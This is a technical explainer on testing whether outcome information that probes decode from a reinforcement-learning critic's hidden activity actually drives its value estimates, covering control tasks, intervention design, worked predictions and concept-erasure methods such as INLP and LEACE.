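# Testing whether the outcome information decoded from a critic drives its value estimates

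## Critics, probes and the difference between decoding and use

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many such agents contain a critic, a neural network or part of one that takes in the agent's current situation and outputs a single number, a forecast of the reward still to come. A simple classifier can often use the activity inside the critic to predict what will happen later, such as which object the agent will reach. The critic may use this information to make its forecast, but the classifier would do just as well if the critic contained the information and based its forecast on something else. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment that changes the information, leaves everything else alone as far as possible, and compares the change in the forecast with a prediction made beforehand.

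### Value, actors and critics

At each time step the agent is in a state, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what can happen next. It picks an action by its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability, and it receives a reward, which is one number and often zero. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies two steps further off counts as 0.81. The value function assigns to each state the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

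V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the step out of state s, and E is the average over all the outcomes that chance and the policy could produce. Value depends on the policy, so the same board position has different values for a strong player and a weak one.

Some reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function and derive the policy from it, and others search for a policy directly. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists actor-critic methods as a third class, which keeps both a value function and a policy. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the difference between the critic's prediction and what then happens is sent to the actor as an error signal, which the actor uses to improve the policy.

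An actor and a critic can be two separate networks, or they can share their early layers and split near the end into a policy head that outputs action probabilities and a value head that outputs the value estimate. The choice affects what information the layers encode. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared the two layouts in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. With PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the separate critic's features carried 41% more information about state values than the shared features did, and 48% less about which action the agent had taken between two successive observations.

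### What the training target leaves out

A critic needs something to learn from. Monte Carlo methods, as the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains, wait until the actual return is known and then move the estimate for the earlier state towards it. Temporal-difference learning, the subject that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, rank as the most important in their book, does not wait. After a single step from state s to the next state s′, with reward r, it moves the estimate for s part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′:

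V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose an agent always walks from A to B to C and, on leaving C, picks up a red gem worth 1, which ends the episode. All value estimates start at 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, they change as follows.

| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
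| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, only the estimate for C rises, because only C leads directly to a reward. The estimate for B begins to rise on the second pass, once the estimate for C is above zero, and the estimate for A begins to rise on the third.

The calculation never uses the gem's colour. Suppose a second chain ends in a blue gem, also worth 1, and the agent can see the gem's colour from every state. The targets in the blue chain are the same as those in the red chain, so a critic that gives the same output for both has no error left to correct.

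If the blue gem is worth only 0.5, the values in its chain become 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and an accurate critic has to distinguish the two chains. One network might compute that a blue gem lies ahead and derive 0.405 from that. Another might have learned that blue pixels lower the output, without representing the agent picking anything up. Both networks predict the same values in these chains and have the same training loss. The target is more complicated for deep agents, since PPO blends temporal-difference errors over several steps, but it is still one number per state.

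Garcin and colleagues make a similar point from theory. They define an optimal representation as the most compressed one that still permits the lowest possible loss. For a critic, this means a separate code for each distinct value, so states that lead to different outcomes of equal value can share a code. This result describes only the information that value training requires, and a trained critic may be far less compressed and contain much more.

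There is also reason to expect a critic to represent outcomes. A value summarizes what may happen in all the states that follow. In a game whose levels keep changing, it may be easier to learn which object the agent will reach and what that object is worth than to learn to map pixels directly to values. A critic could fit its training target either way.

### Probes and probe directions

For any input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the layer's hidden activity. It is also a vector h, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some label from h while the network itself stays fixed. For a critic, the label of interest is an outcome feature, a fact about what happens later in the episode, such as "the agent will reach the red gem". Barez, Wu and colleagues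 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where the weights W and the offset b come from training and g turns the raw score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no label, W can be a single row of weights, w. Moving h along w changes the score, and moving h at right angles to w leaves it as it was. The direction of w is the probe direction.

The outcome is decodable from a layer if the probe predicts it well on states outside the probe's training set. The critic uses the outcome information if changing this information alone changes the value estimate. A critic with just two hidden units can hold decodable information that it doesn't use. Suppose one unit holds the number of steps left to the gem, the other holds +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the value head puts all its weight on the step count. A linear probe then decodes the colour perfectly, but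 changing the colour unit has no effect on the value estimate. A real critic may have several nonlinear layers between the activity under study and the value estimate, so reading one row of weights isn't enough to tell whether the critic uses the information.

### Three ways for information to sit idle

Outcome information may be left over from the input. The gem's colour is in every observation, the early layers pass on much of what they receive, and nothing in training specifically pushes the critic to remove information it doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrates this kind of leftover information with strings of letters. A network was trained to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. In one version of the data, a random half of the strings also contained the letter c, which was irrelevant to the answer. A probe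 could still tell from the trained network's activity, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information and did the main task equally well, which suggests particular caution when probing a critic much larger than its task requires.

A probe can also succeed because the outcome correlates with something else that the critic does use. In the chains with unequal gems, every value on the red side is at least 0.81 and every value on the blue side is at most 0.5, so a probe given only the critic's final output would name the right gem every time. Its accuracy would not reveal that it was only reading the value. In video games, level identity is a likely source of this problem. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate PPO critic carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than shared features did. If each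 level tends to end in the same way, the probe can itself infer the outcome from the level.

If the critic shares layers with the policy, the decoded information may be used only by the policy. When an agent has equally valuable gems to its left and right, activity in the shared layers must in some form determine which way it goes, but the value estimate is the same either way. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best features for the actor separate the parts to accept from those to reject, while the best features for the critic track value and are not sufficient for choosing the right action.

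Giving the critic its own network stops the policy's objective from training the critic's layers directly, but those layers can still carry information they weren't trained to represent, simply because the observations contain a lot of it. In the same experiments, the separate actor carried 37% more information about value than the shared network, even though it had no training signal to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic's influence on the policy led the agent to collect observations that contained more information about value, while the fraction the actor extracted from them barely changed.

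### From probe accuracy to interventions

Most of what researchers know about these pitfalls comes from work on language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Over the next few years, researchers probed translation systems, sentence encoders and vision networks the same way. Some took a successful probe, especially a linear one, as evidence of how the network performed its own task.

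An early worry was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading out information already present in a network's activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by giving probes a task that they could only memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On activity from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so memorisation could account for nearly all of its apparent success. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second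 (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective.

Pimentel and colleagues criticized control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, which they argued makes the task trivial and unlike language. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed a different measure that counts how much effort the probe needs as well as its accuracy.

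Researchers still use control tasks, however. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies two of them to hidden states from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. One gives every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the study's main probes outperformed this control. Probes of a critic need the same precaution, because an episode's outcome often correlates with how long the episode has already lasted.

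Even a selective probe shows only that information can be decoded from a network's activity, not that the network's task requires it. Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated this by training sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one simple encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a comparison on the full data, starting from random embeddings instead reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. Even with random embeddings, though, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

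Belinkov attributes the gap between decoding and use to the set-up of probing experiments. The probe and the network are trained separately, and the experiment ignores the network's own output once the researcher has extracted its activity. Interventions change that activity and measure the effect on the output. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues that used a probe to adjust a language model's activity and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement, which suggests the probe had found something the model used. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt the model. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which decodable properties drive the output. Barez and colleagues now recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions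 to test them.

### Erase, swap, push

Three kinds of edit to a critic's hidden activity can test whether its value estimate depends on the decoded outcome information. Erasure removes that information so that a stated class of probes can no longer read it, and the rest of the network then computes the value from what remains. Activation patching replaces the activity from one state with activity from another state that leads to a different outcome. Steering adds a multiple of the probe direction to the activity, to represent the outcome as more or less likely.

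The test supports the hypothesis if editing the decoded outcome changes the value estimate in the direction and by roughly the amount predicted before the edit, and similar edits to unrelated information do not. If a critic bases its estimate on the gem it expects, swapping red for blue at state A should lower the estimate from 0.81 to about 0.405. A drop of only 0.02 would leave nearly all of the difference in value to some other source. If the two gems were worth the same, the predicted change would be zero, and the swap could not distinguish a critic that uses the expected gem from one that ignores it.

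The result is negative if an edit demonstrably changes the outcome information but the value estimate stays the same, even though the hypothesis predicted a clear change. This counts against the claim that the critic computes value from that information, in that form and at that layer, but it does not rule out every kind of use. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or another route through the network can preserve the output, and that erasure may leave some of the information behind.

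## Preparing the test: outcome labels, layer and predicted change in value

The change in value that an edit should produce depends on which outcome the probe decodes and which layer of the critic is edited. Researchers therefore have to choose an outcome label and a layer before they can predict the change. They also have to record the prediction before the first edit, because otherwise they could interpret almost any change in the value estimate as confirmation.

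### Labelling states by what happened later

The researcher can label a state with an outcome feature only after the episode ends, so they run the trained agent with its weights frozen, store the hidden activity at each step, and then label each step with what followed. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) labelled a puzzle-playing agent's states this way in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, because only the finished episode showed where the agent would go next.

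The outcome label for a state should cover only what happens after it, because value counts only future rewards. Suppose an agent can pick up a coin and carry on playing. If every state in that episode is labelled "coin", a probe can succeed on the later states by detecting that the agent already has the coin, which adds nothing to the value of those states. The label "the agent will still pick up a coin" avoids this problem.

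The label also has to describe an event that gives the agent reward. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so a diamond in view may be worth nothing yet. "The agent will collect a diamond" is therefore a better label than "a diamond is in view". Collecting a diamond is also fairly rare. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, and it collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 episodes.

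Raw accuracy is misleading when one outcome is more common than the other. If 65% of states lead to no diamond, a probe that always predicts "no diamond" is right 65% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the probe's gain over that constant prediction by the largest gain possible. A probe with 90% accuracy would score (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71.

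If the target is poorly specified, the probe can learn a different feature. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and searched their networks for a representation of value without using labels. Pong is zero-sum, so a position's value for one player should be the negative of its value for the other. They recorded each moment from both players' perspectives and trained a probe to give opposite, non-zero outputs for the two. In some layers, the probe learned which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features meet the requirement because they flip when the perspective changes.

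Labelling each state by who won the next point would have tied the probe to an outcome, but the ball's position would still have predicted much of that label. The data would also need states with the same ball path in which the paddle is sometimes in place and sometimes not. A commenter on the post made a similar suggestion, to create artificial states in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts. The critic's value estimate also stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, which left little variation for any outcome feature to explain.

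### Comparing the probe with simpler predictors

A probe on the critic's activity should be compared with the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation, as Bush and colleagues did for their agent. If the two do about equally well, the label may be visible in the input. The critic might still use it, but an edit would then test whether the critic uses a visible feature and give little evidence about whether it predicts what will happen. A linear probe on pixels is a weak baseline, because few facts about a scene are linear in its pixels. A small nonlinear network trained on the same observations is a fairer one.

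Consecutive states are nearly identical, so a random split by state puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Allchin avoids this by splitting the data 70/30 by episode. If episodes reuse the same levels, all episodes from a level should go into either the training set or the test set, especially since Garcin and colleagues found a lot of information about level identity in separate critics.

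Even this does not remove every shortcut. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language-model agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate ranks a failed attempt above a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half, but does no better than chance among attempts at the same task. On 80,036 coding runs, such a predictor scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.500 within tasks. Even when whole tasks were held out, a predictor given only the task description and the name of the code repository scored 0.598 and 0.616 on two collections, again with 0.500 within tasks.

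For a critic, the corresponding check is to compare episodes that start from the same level but end differently, which is possible wherever the policy or the game involves chance. A probe that can't distinguish these episodes may be decoding only the level's usual outcome. The critic may well base its value on that usual outcome, but this is a different hypothesis from the critic using a prediction that changes as the episode unfolds.

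The choice of when to sample the state can also leak the outcome. Sampling halfway through each episode requires the episode's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still playing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead took hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and compared their probes with a baseline that had only the position and the turn count. They also checked that the probes succeeded on a feature that encoded the outcome and failed on random noise and shuffled labels.

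### Fitting a direction that an edit can use

The most accurate probe may still supply a useless direction for editing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why, for probes that predict a continuous quantity by least squares. Describe the activity by its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The probe's weight on each component is then

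weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is zero. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the label, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The unpenalised weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe direction points almost entirely along a component that barely varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

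Emneby and colleagues compared unpenalised and ridge probes in Llama-2-7B, a language model, using the birth years of 8,000 named people. They replaced the model's activity along the probe direction for one person with its activity for another, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, although it decoded birth year less accurately on the data used for fitting. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, an unpenalised probe decoded better than the ridge probe even on held-out data, but steering with it had virtually no effect.

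The theory doesn't cover logistic probes, the usual choice for a label such as coin or key, but the practical lesson probably carries over. If a swap has no effect, the probe direction may be the cause. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty based on the effect of the edits. In a test of a critic, this choice needs a separate set of episodes, because a direction selected for moving the value as predicted will do so on the data used to select it.

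### Choosing a layer upstream of the value head

The usual value head is a single linear layer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, though some critics use a small network instead. With a linear head,

V = w·h + b

where h is the last hidden layer's activity, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding any edit Δh to h changes the value by exactly w·Δh. If w has length 5 and the probe direction has cosine 0.1 with it, moving h by 2 along the probe direction changes V by 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1. The researcher can calculate this without running the critic.

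Such a result is very little evidence about how the critic computes value. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with w, positive or negative, so the same move along a random direction would change V by about 0.6. Edits to reward models, which score text with a single number and have the same linear head, can follow this arithmetic closely. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, added six concept directions, such as agreement and verbosity, to one model's activity and measured how steeply the score rose. The slopes ranged from 0.711 to 1.002, and each was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between that concept's direction and w, so a dot product with w would give nearly the same pattern without any experiment.

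Outcomes are also hard to distinguish from values in the last layer. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that in networks trained to predict numbers, the last layer's activity tends to collapse onto as many dimensions as there are targets. A critic has a single target, so its activity would collapse onto one dimension, aligned with w. A probe trained to separate coin states from key states would then be separating high values from low ones. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same collapse in several layers below the last, but only in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Their networks learned from fixed datasets, whereas a critic's targets shift as the policy improves, so the collapse may be weaker in critics. Researchers can measure how much of a layer's variance lies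 outside its main direction, and if almost none does, they should use an earlier layer.

Outcome information may also fade towards the output. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained linear probes to read an agent's current subgoal from a six-layer transformer. In models trained beyond 100,000 steps, the probes did worse near the output layer.

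Testing the critic's computation therefore requires editing an earlier layer and running all the layers after it. A reasonable choice is a layer where the probe clearly beats the observation baseline and several nonlinear layers follow. A small edit Δh to that layer changes the value by approximately g·Δh, where g is the gradient of the value with respect to the layer's activity. This is no longer a fixed dot product, because g differs from state to state, and the approximation worsens as the edit grows.

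Nadaf's reward models illustrate that a calculation at the output can be misleading about earlier layers. He compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the change in score when he swapped that component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. For one pair of answers, the component with the largest direct contribution was in the last layer, and the one with the largest effect when swapped was in the first. Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support using direct contributions in place of an edit.

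If the actor and critic share layers, editing a shared layer can change both outputs. Researchers should record the action probabilities as well as the value to help distinguish between some of the explanations below.

### Predicting the change: a coin and a key

Suppose each episode ends when the agent reaches either a coin, which pays 10, or a key, which pays 2. Ignore discounting, and let p be the decoded chance of the coin. A critic that uses this information correctly computes

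V = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

In this example, half of the states have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The predictions for two kinds of edit are as follows.

| Edit | Value where p was 0.9 | Value where p was 0.1 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Swap p between the two groups | 2.8 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Set every p to its mean, 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Swapping p from 0.9 to 0.1 should lower the value by 6.4, and the opposite swap should raise it by 6.4. An average over both directions would be zero even if every swap worked, so researchers have to track the direction of each change. Setting every p to 0.5 should remove the difference between the groups and leave the average unchanged.

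Erasure works like this second edit. The value should stop depending on the outcome, but it should not fall on average. A researcher who expected erasure to lower the value would misread a correct result as a failure, and might mistake a drop caused by damage to the network for a success. The average stays exactly constant only because V is linear in p. If the critic's output is not linear in p, the average can shift somewhat, and the prediction should allow for this.

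Each kind of edit therefore needs its own prediction. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) shows this with choices simulated from a model with known parameters. Under the same choice rule, replacing the rewards in the choice history with donor rewards had an effect of 2.060, while setting them all to a constant had an effect of 1.043.

The p in the formula should also be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the states where the probe gives p = 0.9 should lead to the coin. An overconfident probe might give 0.99 and 0.01 for the same two groups, which would raise the predicted change from 6.4 to 7.84 even though the critic is the same.

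### Basing the prediction on the critic's own values

The payoffs of 10 and 2 come from the game, but a trained critic can be wrong about them. If it gives 7 to states that certainly lead to the coin and 3 to states that certainly lead to the key, the formula for this critic is V = 3 + 4p, and the swap should lower the value by 3.2. Predicting the change from the game's payoffs instead would make the edit look half as effective as it was. Coin states may also differ from key states in some other way that affects value, so researchers should match the states on features such as distance and time before estimating the two payoffs from the critic.

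Some critics barely respond to the outcome. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied critics trained alongside language models that solve mathematics problems. They estimated the true value at points within an answer by having the model finish the answer many times from each point and averaging the rewards. These values often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved the opposite way.

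They trace part of this to the training target. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every position in an answer has the same target R. The average squared error over the answer then equals

(mean estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates within the answer

so training directly penalises any variation along the way. The critics did still distinguish between answers. For a critic like this, a swap between two points in the same answer might have a predicted change near zero, while a swap between a promising answer and a failing one could give a usable test. *Hista and Numca* (2026) similarly reports that PPO critics for language models regularly collapse to a simplistic baseline. The first thing to check is therefore whether the unedited value differs between outcomes by much more than its ordinary variation among matched states.

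### Rival explanations and what they predict

If the probe decodes the coin well and coin states have higher values, the critic may be using the outcome, but at least three other explanations would also fit. The predictions below assume an edit that changes only the outcome information.

| Explanation | Swap p from 0.9 to 0.1 | Set every p to 0.5 | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses the outcome | Value falls from 9.2 to 2.8 | Every value becomes 6 | The change scales with the difference in payoff |
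| Critic uses a correlated proxy | No change | No change | Changing the proxy moves the value |
| Critic stores a value without an outcome | No change | No change | Changing the stored value moves the estimate, whatever the outcome |
| Only the policy uses the outcome | No change | No change | Action probabilities change |

The coin's position could be a proxy for the outcome if the coin usually lies on the right of the map. If the probe has learned to detect "right", swapping along its direction also changes the proxy, and the value falls from 9.2 to 2.8, just as it would if the critic used the outcome. We can distinguish the two explanations by testing states with the coin on the left.

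There is good reason to expect proxies. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states in Crafter. In 89.1% of episode pairs, the late inventory lowered the value of both states. Each achievement gives reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that little reward is left. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) suggests that its value probes may measure the number of squares still to be walked. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples in which a language-model critic's estimate did not fall at the step where the underlying error occurred. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that when the value function and policy share a network, accurate value prediction relies on spurious correlations. It presents results from PPO agents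 trained on 200 to 10,000 game levels as consistent with this.

A critic can also learn that a state is worth 9.2 without representing the coin, and nobody can recover the outcome from the value alone. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) therefore propose learning a table of expected future visits alongside the value. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and summing gives the value, as p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2 does for the coin and key. An ordinary critic has no such table and may store only the value.

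If the probe direction mixes outcome with value, an edit along it may copy the donor's stored value instead of changing only the outcome. Adding an unrelated reward to some states can expose this. Suppose one state has p = 0.9 and a guaranteed bonus of 3, so its value is 12.2, and the donor state has p = 0.1 and no bonus, so its value is 2.8. If the edit swaps only the outcome, the bonus stays and the new value should be 5.8. If the edit copies the donor's stored value, the new value should be 2.8. Without the bonus, the new value would be 2.8 in both cases.

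The policy-only explanation applies mainly to layers shared by the policy and the critic, because with fully separate networks an edit to the critic cannot affect the policy. An edit would support this explanation if it made the agent more likely to head for the key but left the value at 9.2.

### Measuring the change in value

Researchers can plot the observed change in value against the predicted change, with one point per edit, and fit a straight line. The edits should cover a range of predictions. For example, changing p from 0.9 to 0.1 predicts a change of −6.4, and changing it from 0.7 to 0.4 predicts −2.4. A slope of 1 through the origin means the value changes as predicted, and a slope near 0 means the edits have almost no effect on it. Emneby and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their probes, and the line for the unpenalised probes was nearly flat.

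If the intercept is −1, for example, the value shifts by −1 even where the predicted change is zero, so the edit is disturbing something besides the outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on causal questions, required in advance that the intercept fall to 0.08 or less and that the slope worsen by no more than 0.05. Those limits suit only that experiment, but any test of a critic can set its own in advance.

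The slope can differ from 1 because of the prediction as well as the critic. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) considers a gradient-based prediction that ranks the effects correctly but underestimates each by about 30%. The slope would then be about 1.4, and a single correction factor could fix the prediction. Researchers should estimate that factor on some edits and test it on others. A correction factor can't fix a prediction that misses an effect entirely, such as an effect that appears only when two components change together.

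Sign agreement is the share of edits that move the value in the predicted direction, excluding those with a predicted change near zero. Guessing gives about 50%. The direction matters because PPO uses value estimates to determine which actions to reinforce. *TPPO* (2026) shows that with a single reward at the end and no discounting, a critic whose estimate moves the wrong way between two states reverses the order of their training signals. But sign agreement can be perfect even when the effect is negligible. If every predicted fall of 6.4 produced a fall of 0.02, the agreement would be 100% and the slope about 0.003.

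Sometimes a hypothesis predicts only the order of the values. Naderi and colleagues expected the critic to value a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe above three versions that lacked one or both, and it did in 95.61% of cases. The baseline for comparison is 25%, because random ordering would rank that state first a quarter of the time.

The remaining measure is the error of the critic's estimates against actual returns, which should rise after an edit that removes information the critic was using. In the coin-and-key example, the mean squared error against individual returns is already 5.76 before any edit, because chance still decides some episodes. Setting every value to 6 raises it to 16, and swapping p between the groups raises it to 46.72. If erasure leaves the error at 5.76, the critic predicts returns just as well without the erased information.

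Averaging many returns from the same state removes most of the noise. For a state with p = 0.9, single returns have a standard deviation of 2.4, and the average of 256 returns has a standard error of 0.15. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) used 256 continuations per state as its reference for language-model critics. It found that an ordinary PPO critic reached only about 78% pairwise accuracy near the end of an answer. A critic that starts with large errors has less accuracy to lose, so this measure is most useful for critics that predict returns well.

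The returns must come from the unedited policy. If the policy and critic share a network, an edit left in place while the agent plays can change where it goes, and the returns would then come from a different policy than the one the critic learned to evaluate. Researchers can avoid this by applying the edit only when the critic evaluates stored states and comparing the new estimates with returns already collected. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample whole episodes or levels, since a hundred states from one episode provide much less evidence than a hundred separate episodes.

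## Erasing the outcome information

Several methods can erase outcome information from a critic's hidden activity, and they differ in what they remove. The same critic's value estimates can therefore appear to depend on that information under one method but not another.

A critic with only two hidden numbers is enough to show this. Let z be the outcome, +1 for the coin and −1 for the key, with both equally common. Let d be a distance score, scaled so that nearer objects score higher:

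d = 0.8z + 0.6e

Here e is independent, bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Coins tend to be nearer than keys in this game, so d depends partly on z. The hidden state is (z, d), and the critic computes V = 6 + 2d. The average value is 7.6 for coin states and 4.4 for key states, although the formula doesn't include z. A good test should show that this critic uses distance and not the outcome.

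### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove information such as gender from word embeddings. For a yes-no label, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activity h. Its weights are w.
2. Multiply every h by P = I − wwᵀ/(w·w), where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe now gives every state the same score.
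3. Train a new probe on the projected activity, remove its direction too, and repeat.
4. Stop when the newest probe does no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues stopped once it scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the combined projection is I minus the sum of all the wwᵀ/(w·w) terms. With more than two classes, one round can remove several directions.

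In the example, a least-squares probe has the direction (1, 0), because z gives the label exactly and d adds nothing. Removing this direction turns (z, d) into (0, d). The value is still 6 + 2d, which correctly shows that this critic doesn't use z. But the erasure is incomplete, since a new probe that uses only the sign of d still predicts the outcome correctly 91% of the time. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes d as well and leaves V = 6 everywhere, making the critic seem to depend entirely on the outcome.

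Even a completed run prevents only linear probes from decoding the outcome. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Why the mean is safer than zero

INLP sets the activity along each removed direction to zero, which may be far from the values it normally takes. Suppose the activity along w is 6 in coin states and 4 in key states, and each unit adds 2 to the value. Setting the activity to 0 lowers the coin values by 12 and the key values by 8, so the average value falls by 10, a change unrelated to the outcome. Setting it to its mean of 5 instead lowers the coin values by 2, raises the key values by 2 and leaves the average unchanged.

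The correction is simple. With μ as the average activity, researchers can use

h′ = μ + P(h − μ)

in place of Ph. The paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure, *LEACE* (2023), proves that this choice of constant minimises the average squared change. It costs nothing in erasure, because adding the same vector to every state doesn't help a linear probe distinguish them. The mean is not always a natural value either. In the example with 6 and 4, no state has an activity of exactly 5, and nonlinear layers could respond oddly to it. It is still much closer to the critic's usual activity than 0 is.

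### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection needs no trained probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the difference between the two classes' average activity, c = μ(coin) − μ(key), and remove that single direction. In the version that preserves the overall mean,

h′ = h − [c·(h − μ) / (c·c)] c

After the erasure, coin and key states have the same average activity. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for erasing a label linearly, meaning that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including the squared and logistic losses normally used to train probes. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average loss is never lower than it would be if every state were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, that replacement makes all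 the states identical, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

On the word embeddings, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only one mean projection for two classes, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. They found that adding random projections after the mean projection reproduced INLP's remaining effects on the embeddings. This suggests that INLP's later rounds remove a lot of arbitrary information.

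Mean projection can still remove more than it needs to. In the example, c = (2, 1.6), and the edit turns the hidden state into about (−0.29e, 0.37e). The value becomes 6 + 0.73e. The edit removes the outcome, but it also shrinks the noise term by more than a third, from 1.2e to 0.73e, even though the noise is unrelated to the outcome.

LEACE avoids this loss. Its general formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

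W rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions and without correlations, a step called whitening. Q then picks out the part of the whitened activity that covaries with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a yes-no outcome, and activity that varies in every direction, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [a·(h − μ) / (a·c)] c

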